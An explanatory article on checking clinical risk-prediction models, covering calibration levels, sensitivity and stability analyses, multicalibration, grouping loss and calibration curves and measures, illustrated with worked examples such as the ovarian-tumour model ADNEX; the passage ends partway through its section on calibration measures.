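# Calibration and sensitivity analysis of clinical machine-learning models

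## Predicted risks in clinical care and three ways to check them

A clinical prediction model is a formula or piece of software that takes facts about a patient, called input attributes, and returns a probability, called the patient's estimated risk. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a condition is present now, such as a malignant ovarian tumour, while a prognostic model estimates the probability of a future event, such as death within 30 days of a heart attack. Input attributes can be continuous, such as age or blood pressure, or discrete, such as sex or tumour stage.

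British general practitioners use a model called QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and help them decide whether to prescribe a statin. Another model, CRASH, is for patients admitted to hospital with traumatic brain injuries. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) show its estimate for a hypothetical 54-year-old, a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months. They also suggest how a doctor might explain such a number. A five-year risk of death of 30% means that out of 100 people with the same characteristics, 30 are expected to die within five years and 70 to live, but nobody can tell the patient which group they will be in.

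*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) cites more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19. Very few reach routine use, partly because, according to Collins and colleagues, developers often fail to evaluate their models properly.

### Building a model and testing it

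Development starts with records of patients whose outcomes the researchers already know. These are the development data. The traditional method, logistic regression, gives each attribute a weight and adds the results up on the scale of log-odds:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the estimated risk, the x's are the patient's attributes, and the b's are the weights that best fit the development data. Machine-learning methods such as random forests (which combine many decision trees) and neural networks are more flexible than a weighted sum. They can capture curved relationships and cases where one attribute changes the effect of another.

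Any of these methods can also overfit, meaning that they fit random patterns in the sample. The model then performs better on its development data than it will on new patients. Collins and colleagues demonstrate this with records of 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. They repeatedly fitted a logistic regression with four clinical predictors and ten random noise variables to samples of 200 to 10,000 patients. They scored each model by its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model fitted to all the patients scored 0.815, while models fitted to small samples scored from 0.7 to just under 1 on their own data.

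Internal validation tries to correct for the inflated score a model gets on the data used to build it, using only patients from the original population. Collins and colleagues generally advise against setting some patients aside as a test group, because in a small dataset the split leaves too few patients both for building the model and for testing it. They prefer cross-validation, which rotates the test group through the whole dataset, or bootstrapping. In bootstrapping, researchers draw a new sample of the same size from their own data, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and repeat the entire model-building procedure on it. They score the resulting model on both the new sample and the original data. The average gap between the two scores over many repeats estimates how optimistic the model's original score was, and the researchers subtract it from that score.

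External validation tests a model on patients from another place, period or setting. For example, ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, was developed with data on 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012. Researchers later tested it on 894 women from 2015 to 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. Collins and colleagues think it is misleading to call a model "validated" after such a study, because many models performed poorly in validation and performance will differ between hospitals and years.

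### From a probability to an action

An estimated risk changes a patient's care when it crosses a decision threshold, the risk at or above which the clinician acts. Surgeons commonly use a threshold of 10% for ADNEX, choosing an advanced operation over a conservative one at or above it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* what this choice implies. Suppose the advanced operation brings a benefit B to a woman with cancer and does a harm H to a woman without it. At risk p, the expected gain from the advanced operation is pB − (1 − p)H, which is zero when B/H = (1 − p)/p. At 10% that ratio is 9, so setting the threshold there means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. A threshold of 5% means accepting up to 19, and one of 40% up to three for every two.

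So the threshold expresses a medical judgement about harms, and reasonable people will set it differently. Clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%. In practice, thresholds are sometimes chosen without weighing harms explicitly. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme, PREDICT, that shows clinical teams how many alerts they would face at several thresholds and lets them choose. One option is the threshold that maximises the Youden index, a statistical score that adds the proportion of patients with the outcome who are correctly classified to the same proportion for patients without it. Van Calster and colleagues reject that index for clinical thresholds because it treats both proportions as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

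The calculation of benefit and harm also assumes that ten in every hundred women given a 10% estimate have cancer. If only three do, the surgeons are accepting far more unnecessary operations than they intended.

### Good ranking with bad numbers

The AUROC, the most commonly reported measure of a model's quality, cannot detect that problem. It measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The AUROC is the probability that a random patient with the outcome has a higher estimated risk than a random patient without it, so it depends only on the order of the estimated risks.

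Calibration is agreement between the estimated risks and the observed proportion of patients who have the outcome. To distinguish calibration from discrimination, Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every probability from ADNEX by 100. A woman's estimated risk of 95% would become 0.95%. Every pair of women would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would remain 0.91, as in the test on 894 women. But no estimate could exceed 1%, so a surgeon who followed the model with a 10% threshold would plan conservative surgery for all 434 women with malignant tumours.

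Conversely, a model could match the observed frequency by giving all 894 women the same estimate of 49%, the overall proportion with cancer. Its estimates would be useless for choosing between patients, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

Milder versions of the divide-by-100 problem occur with real models. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on 2 million British patients. The AUROCs were nearly identical, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But at a risk threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206 because it overestimated risk.

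### Three questions about one number

Suppose a doctor sees an estimated risk of 12% and uses a threshold of 10%. At least three things are worth knowing about that estimate.

**Calibration** is the agreement between estimated risks and how often the outcome occurs. Among patients with an estimated risk of 12%, for example, about 12 in 100 should have the outcome. Checking this requires a group, because a single patient will either have the outcome or not. Statisticians distinguish looser and stricter levels of agreement, depending on how finely they divide the group. The check also requires new patients and their outcomes, so it can take as long as the outcomes take to occur.

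**Sensitivity analysis** examines how the estimated risk changes when the patient's attributes change. For example, one can lower the blood pressure in a patient's record, or change the tumour grade from 2 to 3, and see the new estimate. This requires access to the model but no outcome data, although someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether the change makes sense. Pias, Afrose and colleagues, in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, did this with models that predict death in hospital. Although the researchers had already adjusted the models' outputs towards observed frequencies, the models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in synthetic records of seriously ill patients. The researchers inferred nearly all the labels from published ranges for vital signs, so the figure is not a direct estimate of how many patients the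 models would miss on a ward. The result does show that testing on ordinary data can leave large gaps unexamined.

**Prediction instability** is how much a patient's estimated risk would change if the model had been developed from another sample. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, use the statistician Frank Harrell's term "example model" for any developed model, because a different sample of the same size would have produced a different one. Individual estimates can vary widely even when the AUROC hardly changes, because the AUROC summarises performance across all patients. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, built a model of 30-day mortality after a heart attack on 500 patients, 35 of whom died, and then rebuilt it on bootstrap samples.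 The AUROC mostly stayed between 0.77 and 0.82, but for a patient with an original estimate of 20%, the rebuilt models' estimates ranged from about 0 to 80%. When the researchers used the full dataset of 40,830 patients, that range narrowed to between 15% and 25%.

A wide interval around a patient's predicted risk matters most when it includes the decision threshold. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* points out that with a 10% threshold for statins, an interval from 30% to 95% may be harmless because the doctor would prescribe anyway. An interval from 5% to 30% leaves it unclear whether to prescribe.

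A patient's predicted risk can also vary with the choice of method. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) applied five methods to the same 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a clot that usually forms in the leg. Three of the resulting models each had an AUROC of 0.84, but they gave one patient risks of 2.8%, 1.2% and 1.1%, on either side of the 2% threshold. Riley and Collins exclude such comparisons from their definition of stability, holding the building procedure fixed so that only the sample varies.

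The instability check requires the development data and the full procedure for building the model. A hospital that buys a closed commercial model can test its calibration on local patients and feed it altered records, but cannot rebuild it without the vendor's help.

### One patient, three models

A model that does well on one of these questions may do poorly on the others. Suppose a 64-year-old woman is admitted to hospital after a heart attack, and three models all estimate her risk of dying within 30 days at 12%. That night her systolic blood pressure falls from 130 to 80, a sign of serious danger. The numbers below are invented.

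| How the model came about | Deaths per 100 local patients with an estimate of 12% | Her estimate after the fall in blood pressure | Her original estimate across rebuilt models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dataset, very few patients with low blood pressure | 12 | 12% | 11% to 13% |
| Large dataset from a hospital with much sicker patients | 4 | 45% | 11% to 13% |
| Dataset of 500 patients | 12 | 45% | 3% to 35% |

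A model trained on data with few low-blood-pressure patients can be well calibrated and stable yet completely miss the deterioration of such a patient. Suppose the model estimates a 12% risk of death for each of 1,000 patients. Of the 50 with very low blood pressure, half die, which is 25 deaths. Of the other 950, 10% die, which is 95 deaths. The total of 120 deaths matches the prediction, but the estimate is far too low for the 50 patients in most danger.

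The predicted risk from the model built at the hospital with sicker patients changes sensibly when blood pressure falls, but its overall level is wrong for local patients. Rebuilding the model changes its predictions little, so the error would remain, and more data from the same hospital would not correct it.

The model built from 500 patients predicts risks that match observed frequencies, and it responds correctly to changes in its inputs. But a model built from another sample could easily have put her risk at 3%, well under a 10% threshold. Riley and colleagues note that large instability makes miscalibration more likely, so this model's good calibration was somewhat lucky. The checks are therefore not fully independent, and a team that finds wide swings between rebuilt models has reason to expect calibration problems later.

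### What "sensitivity" and "stability" mean

In diagnostic testing, sensitivity is the proportion of patients with the outcome whom the test or model flags. If an alarm fires for 80 of every 100 patients who develop sepsis, its sensitivity is 80%. This quantity depends on the decision threshold and does not directly measure how an estimate changes when an attribute changes. Because "sensitivity" is used for both, "true-positive rate" is a clearer name for the diagnostic measure.

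In medical papers, "sensitivity analysis" also very commonly means repeating a study's analysis under other assumptions to see whether the conclusion holds. *A tutorial on sensitivity analyses in clinical trials* (Thabane, Mbuagbaw and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a trial of an online programme against risky drinking among students. The main analysis covered all 2,336 participants who answered the follow-up survey and found no significant effect. A second analysis, confined to the 408 who drank riskily at the start, suggested a small benefit. In meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, the usual version is to drop some studies and pool the rest again. *Sensitivity Analysis in Meta‐Analysis* (Aung, Jurak and colleagues, 2026) mentions removing those at high risk of bias. The developers of a prediction model may likewise refit it with a different treatment of missing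 values and report this as a sensitivity analysis, but the paper may not show how the model's prediction changes when a patient's blood pressure drops.

People who study mathematical models in general use "sensitivity analysis" to mean the study of how a model's inputs relate to its output. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) uses the standard definition, which is apportioning the uncertainty in a model's output to its different inputs. It distinguishes this from uncertainty analysis, which measures how large the output's uncertainty is. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) also distinguishes local methods, which examine one point (one patient, say), from global methods, which cover the whole range of possible inputs and generally require a probability distribution over them.

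A prediction model is stable if rebuilt versions of it give similar estimates for the same patient. Its estimates can still vary with the patient's attributes. A model that gave every heart-attack patient the average risk of 7% would be very stable if its developers had a large sample, but it would ignore all differences between patients. In a good model, the estimated risk rises steeply when blood pressure collapses, and it rises by about the same amount in every rebuilt version.

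Pias and colleagues similarly distinguish responsiveness, a model's ability to react to substantial changes in its inputs, from robustness, its ability to resist small disturbances such as noise. One common approach to robustness limits how fast the output can change as the inputs change. They warn that optimising a clinical model this way could make it even less sensitive to a patient who is getting worse. They don't test this claim, but it is plausible, because a limit strict enough to suppress noise may also suppress the rise in estimated risk that should alert a doctor.

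## The theory of calibration and its four levels

One can check calibration across all patients, among patients who received the same estimate, or among patients with exactly the same attributes. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish four levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong. A model can pass at one level and fail at the next, so a hospital learns little from the claim that a model is "well calibrated" without knowing the level.

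In the definitions below, Y is 1 for a patient who has the outcome and 0 for one who does not, p is the estimated risk, L = log(p/(1 − p)) is its log-odds, and x is the set of attributes the model uses.

| Level | Formal condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of Y = average of p | The estimates are right on average over all patients |
| Weak | A logistic regression of Y on L has intercept 0 and slope 1 | The estimates are also neither too spread out nor too bunched together |
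| Moderate | Average of Y given p = z is z, for every z | Among patients with an estimate of 12%, 12% have the outcome |
| Strong | Average of Y given x is p(x), for every x | The same holds for every combination of attributes |

### Mean and weak calibration

Mean calibration is a weak requirement. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of a place where it rains on half the days. A forecaster who says 50% every day meets the requirement, and so does one who always says 0% or 100% and is always right.

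Weak calibration adds a condition on the spread of the estimates. Suppose a model estimates a 10% risk for half its patients and a 50% risk for the other half, and the outcome occurs in 20% of the low-risk patients and 40% of the high-risk ones. The average estimate is correct, since it and the overall proportion are both 30%, but the estimates are too far apart. The log-odds of the estimates are −2.20 and 0, and those of the observed proportions are −1.39 and −0.41. With only two groups, the regression line passes through both points, so the calibration slope is 0.98/2.20, or about 0.45.

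A slope below 1 means that high risk estimates are too high and low ones too low, which is the usual result of overfitting. Van Calster and colleagues showed this in a simulation by fitting a logistic regression with the correct formula to only 100 patients. On 10,000 new patients, the slope was 0.80, and the average estimated risk was 55%, compared with an observed rate of 49%. When they developed the model on 10,000 patients instead, the slope was 1.00.

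A model's estimates can also have the right spread but the wrong mean, and weak calibration requires both to be right. Van Calster and colleagues' 2024 guidance analysed a test of the ovarian tumour model ADNEX on 894 women. The slope was 0.93, close to the ideal of 1, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted overall.

### Weak calibration with every estimate wrong

An intercept and a slope describe a straight line, so they can miss a bend. To see exactly what they miss, consider how logistic regression chooses the intercept a and the slope b. It maximises the log-likelihood

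Σ [ Y(a + bL) − log(1 + exp(a + bL)) ]

and setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives two conditions, called the score equations:

Σ (Y − q) = 0 and Σ L(Y − q) = 0

Here q is the fitted risk, whose log-odds are a + bL. If a = 0 and b = 1, then q equals the model's estimate p. A model is therefore weakly calibrated exactly when its errors, Y − p, sum to zero both before and after each is multiplied by L.

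Many patterns of error satisfy both conditions. Take three groups of equal size with these results:

| Estimated risk | Observed proportion | Average error | L | L × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | +0.05 | −1.39 | −0.07 |
| 50% | 40% | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 85% | +0.05 | +1.39 | +0.07 |

Both columns of errors sum to zero, so the intercept is exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1. No other pair fits as well, because the log-likelihood has a single peak whenever the estimates differ from one another. Yet all three estimates are wrong, the middle one by ten percentage points.

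An ordinary logistic regression always has a perfect calibration intercept and slope on its development data, so these values are not evidence that its risk estimates are accurate. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood solves the score equations, which make its errors sum to zero, both alone and after multiplication by each attribute. Since L is a weighted sum of the attributes, the errors also sum to zero after multiplication by L, and both conditions for weak calibration are met. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a skewed variable, such as a blood marker, and fitted a model that left out the logarithm. The intercept and slope were perfect on those data, but a flexible curve of observed against estimated risk was visibly off the diagonal. Leaving out a strong interaction between two attributes had the same effect.

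On new patients, the calibration intercept and slope are informative, and sometimes they are enough to assess moderate calibration. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (Sadatsafavi and Petkau, 2024) points out that weak and moderate calibration are equivalent when the true log-odds are a linear function of the estimated log-odds.

### Moderate calibration and the unattainable fourth level

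Moderate calibration is what most people mean by the word "calibration", but it can still hide errors. Suppose a model gives everyone an estimate of 20%. Half the patients smoke, and 30% of them have the outcome, against 10% of the non-smokers. The model records smoking but gives it no weight. Its estimates are moderately calibrated, since 20% of the patients told 20% have the outcome, but they are wrong for every smoker and every non-smoker. (The slope is undefined when all estimates are equal, but one could build the same pattern at every level of estimated risk.)

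Van Calster and colleagues give a less artificial example with 10 million simulated patients. Each patient has four attributes with three possible values each, which makes 81 combinations. They tested a model with two weights that were too large and two that were too small. The errors cancelled out among patients with the same estimate, so the calibration curve lay on the diagonal even though the 81 combinations were scattered around it.

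Strong calibration would rule this out, and a patient would want it, but Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian. The model's formula would have to match how the outcome arises, including every curved effect and interaction, and nobody knows that formula or whether one exists. The weights would also have to be right, but weights fitted to a finite sample tend to produce estimates that are too extreme for new patients, even when each weight is unbiased. Errors in measuring the attributes distort the weights further, and these errors differ between hospitals. In the simulation, 10,000 development patients were not enough to put the 81 combinations on the diagonal, even with the correct formula and no measurement error.

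Checking for strong calibration is usually impossible too. With 100 patients spread over 81 combinations of attributes, many combinations contained only one person, so their observed proportion could only be 0% or 100%. With a continuous attribute such as blood pressure, every patient can have a unique combination. Van Calster and colleagues add that pursuing strong calibration may backfire because it encourages complex models that overfit.

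Their positive argument for moderate calibration is about decisions. It uses net benefit, the proportion of true positives minus the proportion of false positives weighted by the odds of the decision threshold, t/(1 − t). If a model is moderately calibrated, a proportion p of the patients with estimate p have the outcome. Treating those patients then contributes, per patient,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

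which is positive above the threshold and negative below it. A doctor who treats exactly the patients at or above the threshold collects all the positive contributions and none of the negative ones. So the net benefit cannot be lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one.

Weak calibration gives no such guarantee. In the three-group example with a threshold of 22%, treating everyone would be better than following the model, because a doctor who follows it leaves the lowest group untreated even though 25% of those patients have the outcome.

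The guarantee for moderate calibration is modest, since it only compares the model with treating everyone and treating no one. In the smoking example, using the model with a threshold of 15% means treating everyone, for a net benefit of 0.059. Treating only the smokers would give 0.088 and spare the non-smokers, whose 10% risk is too low to justify the harms of treatment.

### Calibration within subgroups

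The natural remedy is to check calibration separately in smokers and non-smokers. Such checks can find problems. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models*, which used data on millions of people, found that calibration was consistently worse at the extremes of age and in people with certain existing conditions, such as heart failure.

The levels also apply within subgroups. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports a ratio of observed to expected outcomes of 1.00 for Black, White, female and male patients, which is perfect mean calibration in each group. However, the average gap between estimated risk and a smoothed observed risk was larger for Black patients, at 1.5 percentage points compared with 0.8 to 1.2 for the other groups. This difference is small, but even a large one could not be detected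 from the ratio.

Checking calibration only in a few broad groups also leaves a loophole. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from lending. A bank could assign every member of a disadvantaged community that community's average chance of repaying a loan. The estimates would be perfectly calibrated for the community, but its most reliable borrowers would lose out because their chances would be understated. Requiring calibration in every conceivable subgroup would close the loophole, but that would amount to requiring perfect predictions, which no small sample can support.

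Their compromise, multicalibration, requires calibration in every sufficiently large subgroup that a simple rule can pick out from the recorded data, such as the subgroups defined by each combination of four yes-or-no attributes. Among members of a subgroup who receive the estimate v, the average true risk must lie within a tolerance α of v. A small fraction of patients may be exempt where few members of a subgroup share an estimate. The subgroups can overlap, and nobody has to name the vulnerable ones in advance.

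An algorithm can achieve this by correcting an existing model. It looks for a cell (the patients in one subgroup with roughly the same estimate) where the average error exceeds α, shifts the estimates in that cell to remove the error, and searches again. Shifting a cell by its average error d lowers the mean squared error in the cell by d², so every correction brings the estimates closer to the true risks and the process must eventually stop. Multicalibration therefore involves essentially no loss of accuracy, unlike many fairness requirements.

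In the simplest version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' analysis, which they go on to improve, the sample required for multicalibration grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, but with the sixth power of 1/α and of 1/γ, where γ is the smallest subgroup's share of the population. Halving that share therefore multiplies the bound on sample size by 64.

Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, applied the method to models that predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted. They used 160,016 visits to one Boston hospital and 22,222 to a children's hospital, and measured the average calibration error across groups defined by race, ethnicity and gender together:

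| | No correction | Correcting each attribute separately | Correcting the combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General hospital | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Children's hospital | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |

The AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its original value. The improvement is worthwhile but partial. The algorithm's target was an error of at most 0.01, but most of the original error remained on the test patients. Some of the remaining error is probably chance variation in small groups. To avoid overfitting, the algorithm excluded groups below 0.1% of the sample, or about 22 visits at the children's hospital, where American Indian or Alaska Native patients made only 28 visits.

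Larger datasets allow calibration within smaller subgroups. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) adapted a recalibration algorithm for established models of cardiovascular and fracture risk, using data on over a million people for each. Even so, they set a minimum subgroup size of 5,000 and had no data from an outside institution, according to the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*.

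A less demanding alternative is multiaccuracy, which requires only that the average error be near zero in each subgroup. This amounts to mean calibration for many subgroups at once. *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025) found that its benefits persisted when the population changed. Multiaccuracy reduced the average subgroup error in the new population by 71.8% in two experiments, one simulating a change of place and time and the other simulating the effects of migration.

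### Grouping loss

Subgroup checks find particular errors that moderate calibration hides. Machine-learning researchers call the total hidden error "grouping loss". *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) explains how it contributes to a model's overall error.

Let Q be the proportion with the outcome among patients with the same attributes, and C the proportion among patients with the same estimate. The average squared difference between estimate and outcome, known as the Brier score, then splits into three parts:

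E(p − Y)² = E(p − C)² + E(C − Q)² + E(Q − Y)²

The Brier score is the sum of the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss, which would remain even if every patient's estimate equalled Q. In the smoking example, C is 0.2 for everyone and Q is 0.1 or 0.3. The calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.1² = 0.01, and the irreducible loss is the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15. The Brier score is therefore 0.16. A reader could not tell from that score alone whether a better model was possible.

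A calibrated model can make the best possible decisions and still get every patient's probability wrong. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct such a model, whose estimates always fall on the same side of the decision threshold as the true probability, Q. The wrong probabilities can do harm because patients and doctors don't all use the same threshold.

Nobody can compute the grouping loss directly, because Q is unobserved, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They take cases with the same estimate, divide them into regions by their attributes, and compare the observed proportions. Suppose the estimate is 70% and two equally large regions have proportions of 60% and 80%. The grouping loss among these cases is then at least 0.01, and more if Q also varies within the regions. The method has to correct for chance variation between small regions and for the false variation caused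 by putting slightly different estimates into one bin. They found grouping loss in image and text classifiers, notably when the data differed from the training data. These results don't establish how large it typically is in clinical models.

### Does a patient have a true risk?

Q depends on which attributes are on record, even though it looks like the patient's true risk. Suppose a new blood test divides the smokers into two equal halves, with risks of 10% and 50%. The model's estimates and the patients' outcomes stay the same, so the Brier score is still 0.16. But the grouping loss rises from 0.01 to 0.03, and the "irreducible" loss falls from 0.15 to 0.13. A smoker's Q, which was 30%, is now 10% or 50%, and another test could change it again.

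Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to indefinitely many groups, each with its own frequency of the outcome. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, traces the problem to the logician John Venn in 1866 and illustrates it with six patients, three of whom will have the outcome. There are nine ways to sort them into a high-risk trio with two outcomes and a low-risk trio with one. All nine have identical calibration and discrimination, but each patient is in the high-risk trio in some and the low-risk trio in others.

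Real models differ in the same way. Stern cites a study in which Lemeshow and colleagues compared two models for predicting death in intensive care, using data from 11,320 patients. The models had similar calibration and discrimination, and their estimates differed by only one percentage point on average, but for 19.8% of patients they differed by more than 20 points. One model used 12 risk factors and the other used 13, with only three in common.

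Dawid sees little evidence that a patient's risk would approach a fixed value, which he calls "deep" risk, as more facts about the patient were added. Each added fact shrinks the group of matching people, until only the patient is left. With enough physical detail, even a coin toss might have a probability of 0 or 1.

Dawid has more success starting from the forecasts. If rain falls every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is moderately calibrated, but not on the odd days alone. Dawid's strictest test requires calibration in every subset that can be selected using the forecaster's information, much like multicalibration without the limit on complexity. Any two sets of forecasts that use the same information and pass this test must agree in the long run. In that sense, the information determines the risks. But no method can guarantee forecasts that pass, and changing the forecasts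 for a few individuals would not affect the result, so the test cannot determine any one person's risk. Dawid's view is that "there are no such things" as objective individual risks that hold regardless of information.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, agree, citing 59,400 ovarian cancer models that often gave the same patient very different estimates. They still think that a model's benefit across a population is enough to justify using it. Lemeshow and colleagues, based on their intensive care data, advised against using such models to decide on an individual's care. The net benefit argument favours Barreñada and colleagues as long as the alternative is to treat everyone alike. It is weaker when the doctor knows something relevant that the model leaves out, such as the result of that blood test. In that case, Dawid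 advises using the deeper information rather than the cruder average.

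## Calibration curves, summary measures and tests

Researchers check moderate calibration with a calibration curve, which plots the observed proportion of outcomes against estimated risk. Because most models give nearly every patient a different estimate, they must pool patients with similar estimates, and how they do this affects every number they compute from the curve.

The test of ADNEX on 894 women is a useful running example because Van Calster and colleagues calculated nearly every common measure for it. The model ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but its risk estimates were too low, which only some of the measures show.

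### Drawing the curve

*Towards reliable predictive analytics* (De Cock Campo, 2023) describes three ways to estimate a calibration curve. In the simplest, grouping, researchers sort patients by estimated risk and divide them into ten equal-sized groups (deciles). They then plot one point per group, with the average estimated risk on the horizontal axis and the proportion of patients with the outcome on the vertical axis. A point above the diagonal means that the model underestimated risk in that group.

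Dividing 894 women into ten groups puts 89 or 90 in each. If 18 of 90 have cancer, the observed proportion is 20% and its standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/90), or 4.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 percentage points either side. Using five larger groups would make the observed proportions more precise, but each group would mix patients who differ more from one another. Mixing patients can hide errors. Suppose a model estimates a 40% risk for half of a group and 80% for the other half, but the outcome occurs in 50% of the first half and 70% of the second. The group's average estimate and observed proportion are both 60%, so its point lies on the diagonal even though the estimates are 10 percentage points too low for the first half and 10 too high for the second.

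The second method is the logistic recalibration model, the regression behind weak calibration:

log( o / (1 − o) ) = a + bL

Here L is the log-odds of the estimated risk and o is the fitted observed risk. The curve has only two parameters to estimate, so it is stable even in small samples. But it is a straight line on the log-odds scale, so *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) rejects it for assessing moderate calibration.

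The third method, smoothing, allows the calibration curve to bend. One popular smoother is loess (locally estimated scatterplot smoothing). To find the curve's height at an estimated risk of 12%, the software takes the patients whose estimates are nearest to 12%, often 75% of the sample, and gives the closest ones the most weight. It fits a line or a parabola to their outcomes, coded 0 and 1, and records the fitted value at 12%. It repeats this along the whole axis. Restricted cubic splines instead fit a single logistic regression to all patients, with extra curved terms in L. These terms form cubic pieces that join smoothly at a few chosen points, called knots, and become straight lines beyond the outermost knots.

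Both smoothers have a setting that works much like the number of groups. A wider loess window or fewer knots will flatten bumps that are due to chance, but will also flatten real bends in the curve.

The smoothing software estimates a standard error at each point of the curve, and the usual 95% confidence band extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the curve. Researchers can also get a band by refitting the curve to many bootstrap samples. Such bands are normally pointwise, meaning the 95% applies to each estimated risk separately. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, there is therefore more than a 5% chance that the diagonal falls outside the band somewhere.

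The curve can be misleading at its ends. De Cock Campo simulated 1,000 cases of a count outcome and used the true expected values as the predictions. The smoothed curve still drifted off the diagonal at high values, where there were few cases and the band was wide. A histogram of the estimates under the plot helps readers spot regions with few cases.

For ADNEX, the loess curve lies almost entirely above the diagonal, which shows that the model underestimated the risk of cancer across almost the whole range of predictions.

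### Overall level and spread

The next table gives the formula for each measure and its value for ADNEX. The last column shows the values after Van Calster and colleagues adjusted the risk estimates using the logistic recalibration model fitted to the same 894 women. Y is 1 for a woman with cancer and 0 otherwise, p is her estimated risk, o is the height of the smoothed curve at p, and ȳ is the overall proportion with cancer.

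| Measure | Formula | ADNEX (95% interval) | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | Sum of Y / sum of p | 1.23 (1.17 to 1.29) | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | a, with b held at 1 | 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01) | 0.00 |
| Calibration slope | b | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05) | 1.00 |
| ECE | Average over groups, weighted by size, of the absolute gap between mean p and observed proportion | 0.091 (0.072 to 0.117) | 0.017 |
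| ICI | Average absolute gap between p and o | 0.094 (0.074 to 0.118) | 0.014 |
| Estimated calibration index (ECI) | Sum of (p − o)² / sum of (p − ȳ)² | 0.105 (0.063 to 0.160) | 0.002 |
| Brier score | Average of (p − Y)² | 0.133 (0.118 to 0.147) | 0.118 |

The O:E ratio, the number of observed events divided by the number expected, is the easiest summary measure to interpret. ADNEX's estimates add up to about 353 cancers, but there were 434, so the ratio is about 1.23. The average estimate was 39.5%, and the observed proportion was 48.5%. A ratio of 1 would establish only mean calibration.

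Multiplying a woman's estimate by 1.23 would also be a mistake. The intercept better indicates the error at different risks. An intercept of 0.81 means adding 0.81 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.25. If that shift applied equally to everyone, an estimate of 10% would become 20%, 50% would become 69%, and 90% would become 95%. A woman with a real risk of 10% would have received an estimate of about 5%, well below the surgeons' usual 10% threshold. The O:E ratio does not show that the relative error is so large among low-risk women.

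Readers should check which intercept a paper reports. The value of 0.81 comes from a fit with the slope held at 1, so it measures the overall level. When software estimates a and b together, a is the correction for a patient with an estimate of 50% (L = 0).

The interval around ADNEX's slope includes 1, so the spread of the estimates was about right. Someone who saw only this slope and the AUROC could easily conclude that the model needed no correction. Even the intercept and slope together can fail to show a bend in the curve, as in the earlier example with three groups.

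### Average distance from the diagonal

ECE and ICI detect bends in the calibration curve. Their values for ADNEX, 0.091 and 0.094, mean that the estimates differed from the observed risks by about nine percentage points on average. Neither measure shows whether the estimates were too high or too low, which are opposite problems for a surgeon. In this case, comparing ECE with the O:E ratio reveals the direction. The average estimate was 9.0 points too low, and the grouped errors averaged 9.1 points in absolute size, so hardly any errors cancelled out and nearly all of them must have been underestimates.

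An average also does not show how the errors are distributed. E50, E90 and Emax are the median, 90th percentile and maximum of the absolute differences between p and o. If the curve is exactly right for 80% of patients and off by ten percentage points for the rest, ICI is two points, E50 is zero, and E90 and Emax are both ten. Emax often depends on the sparse end of the curve, where a few patients can determine its value.

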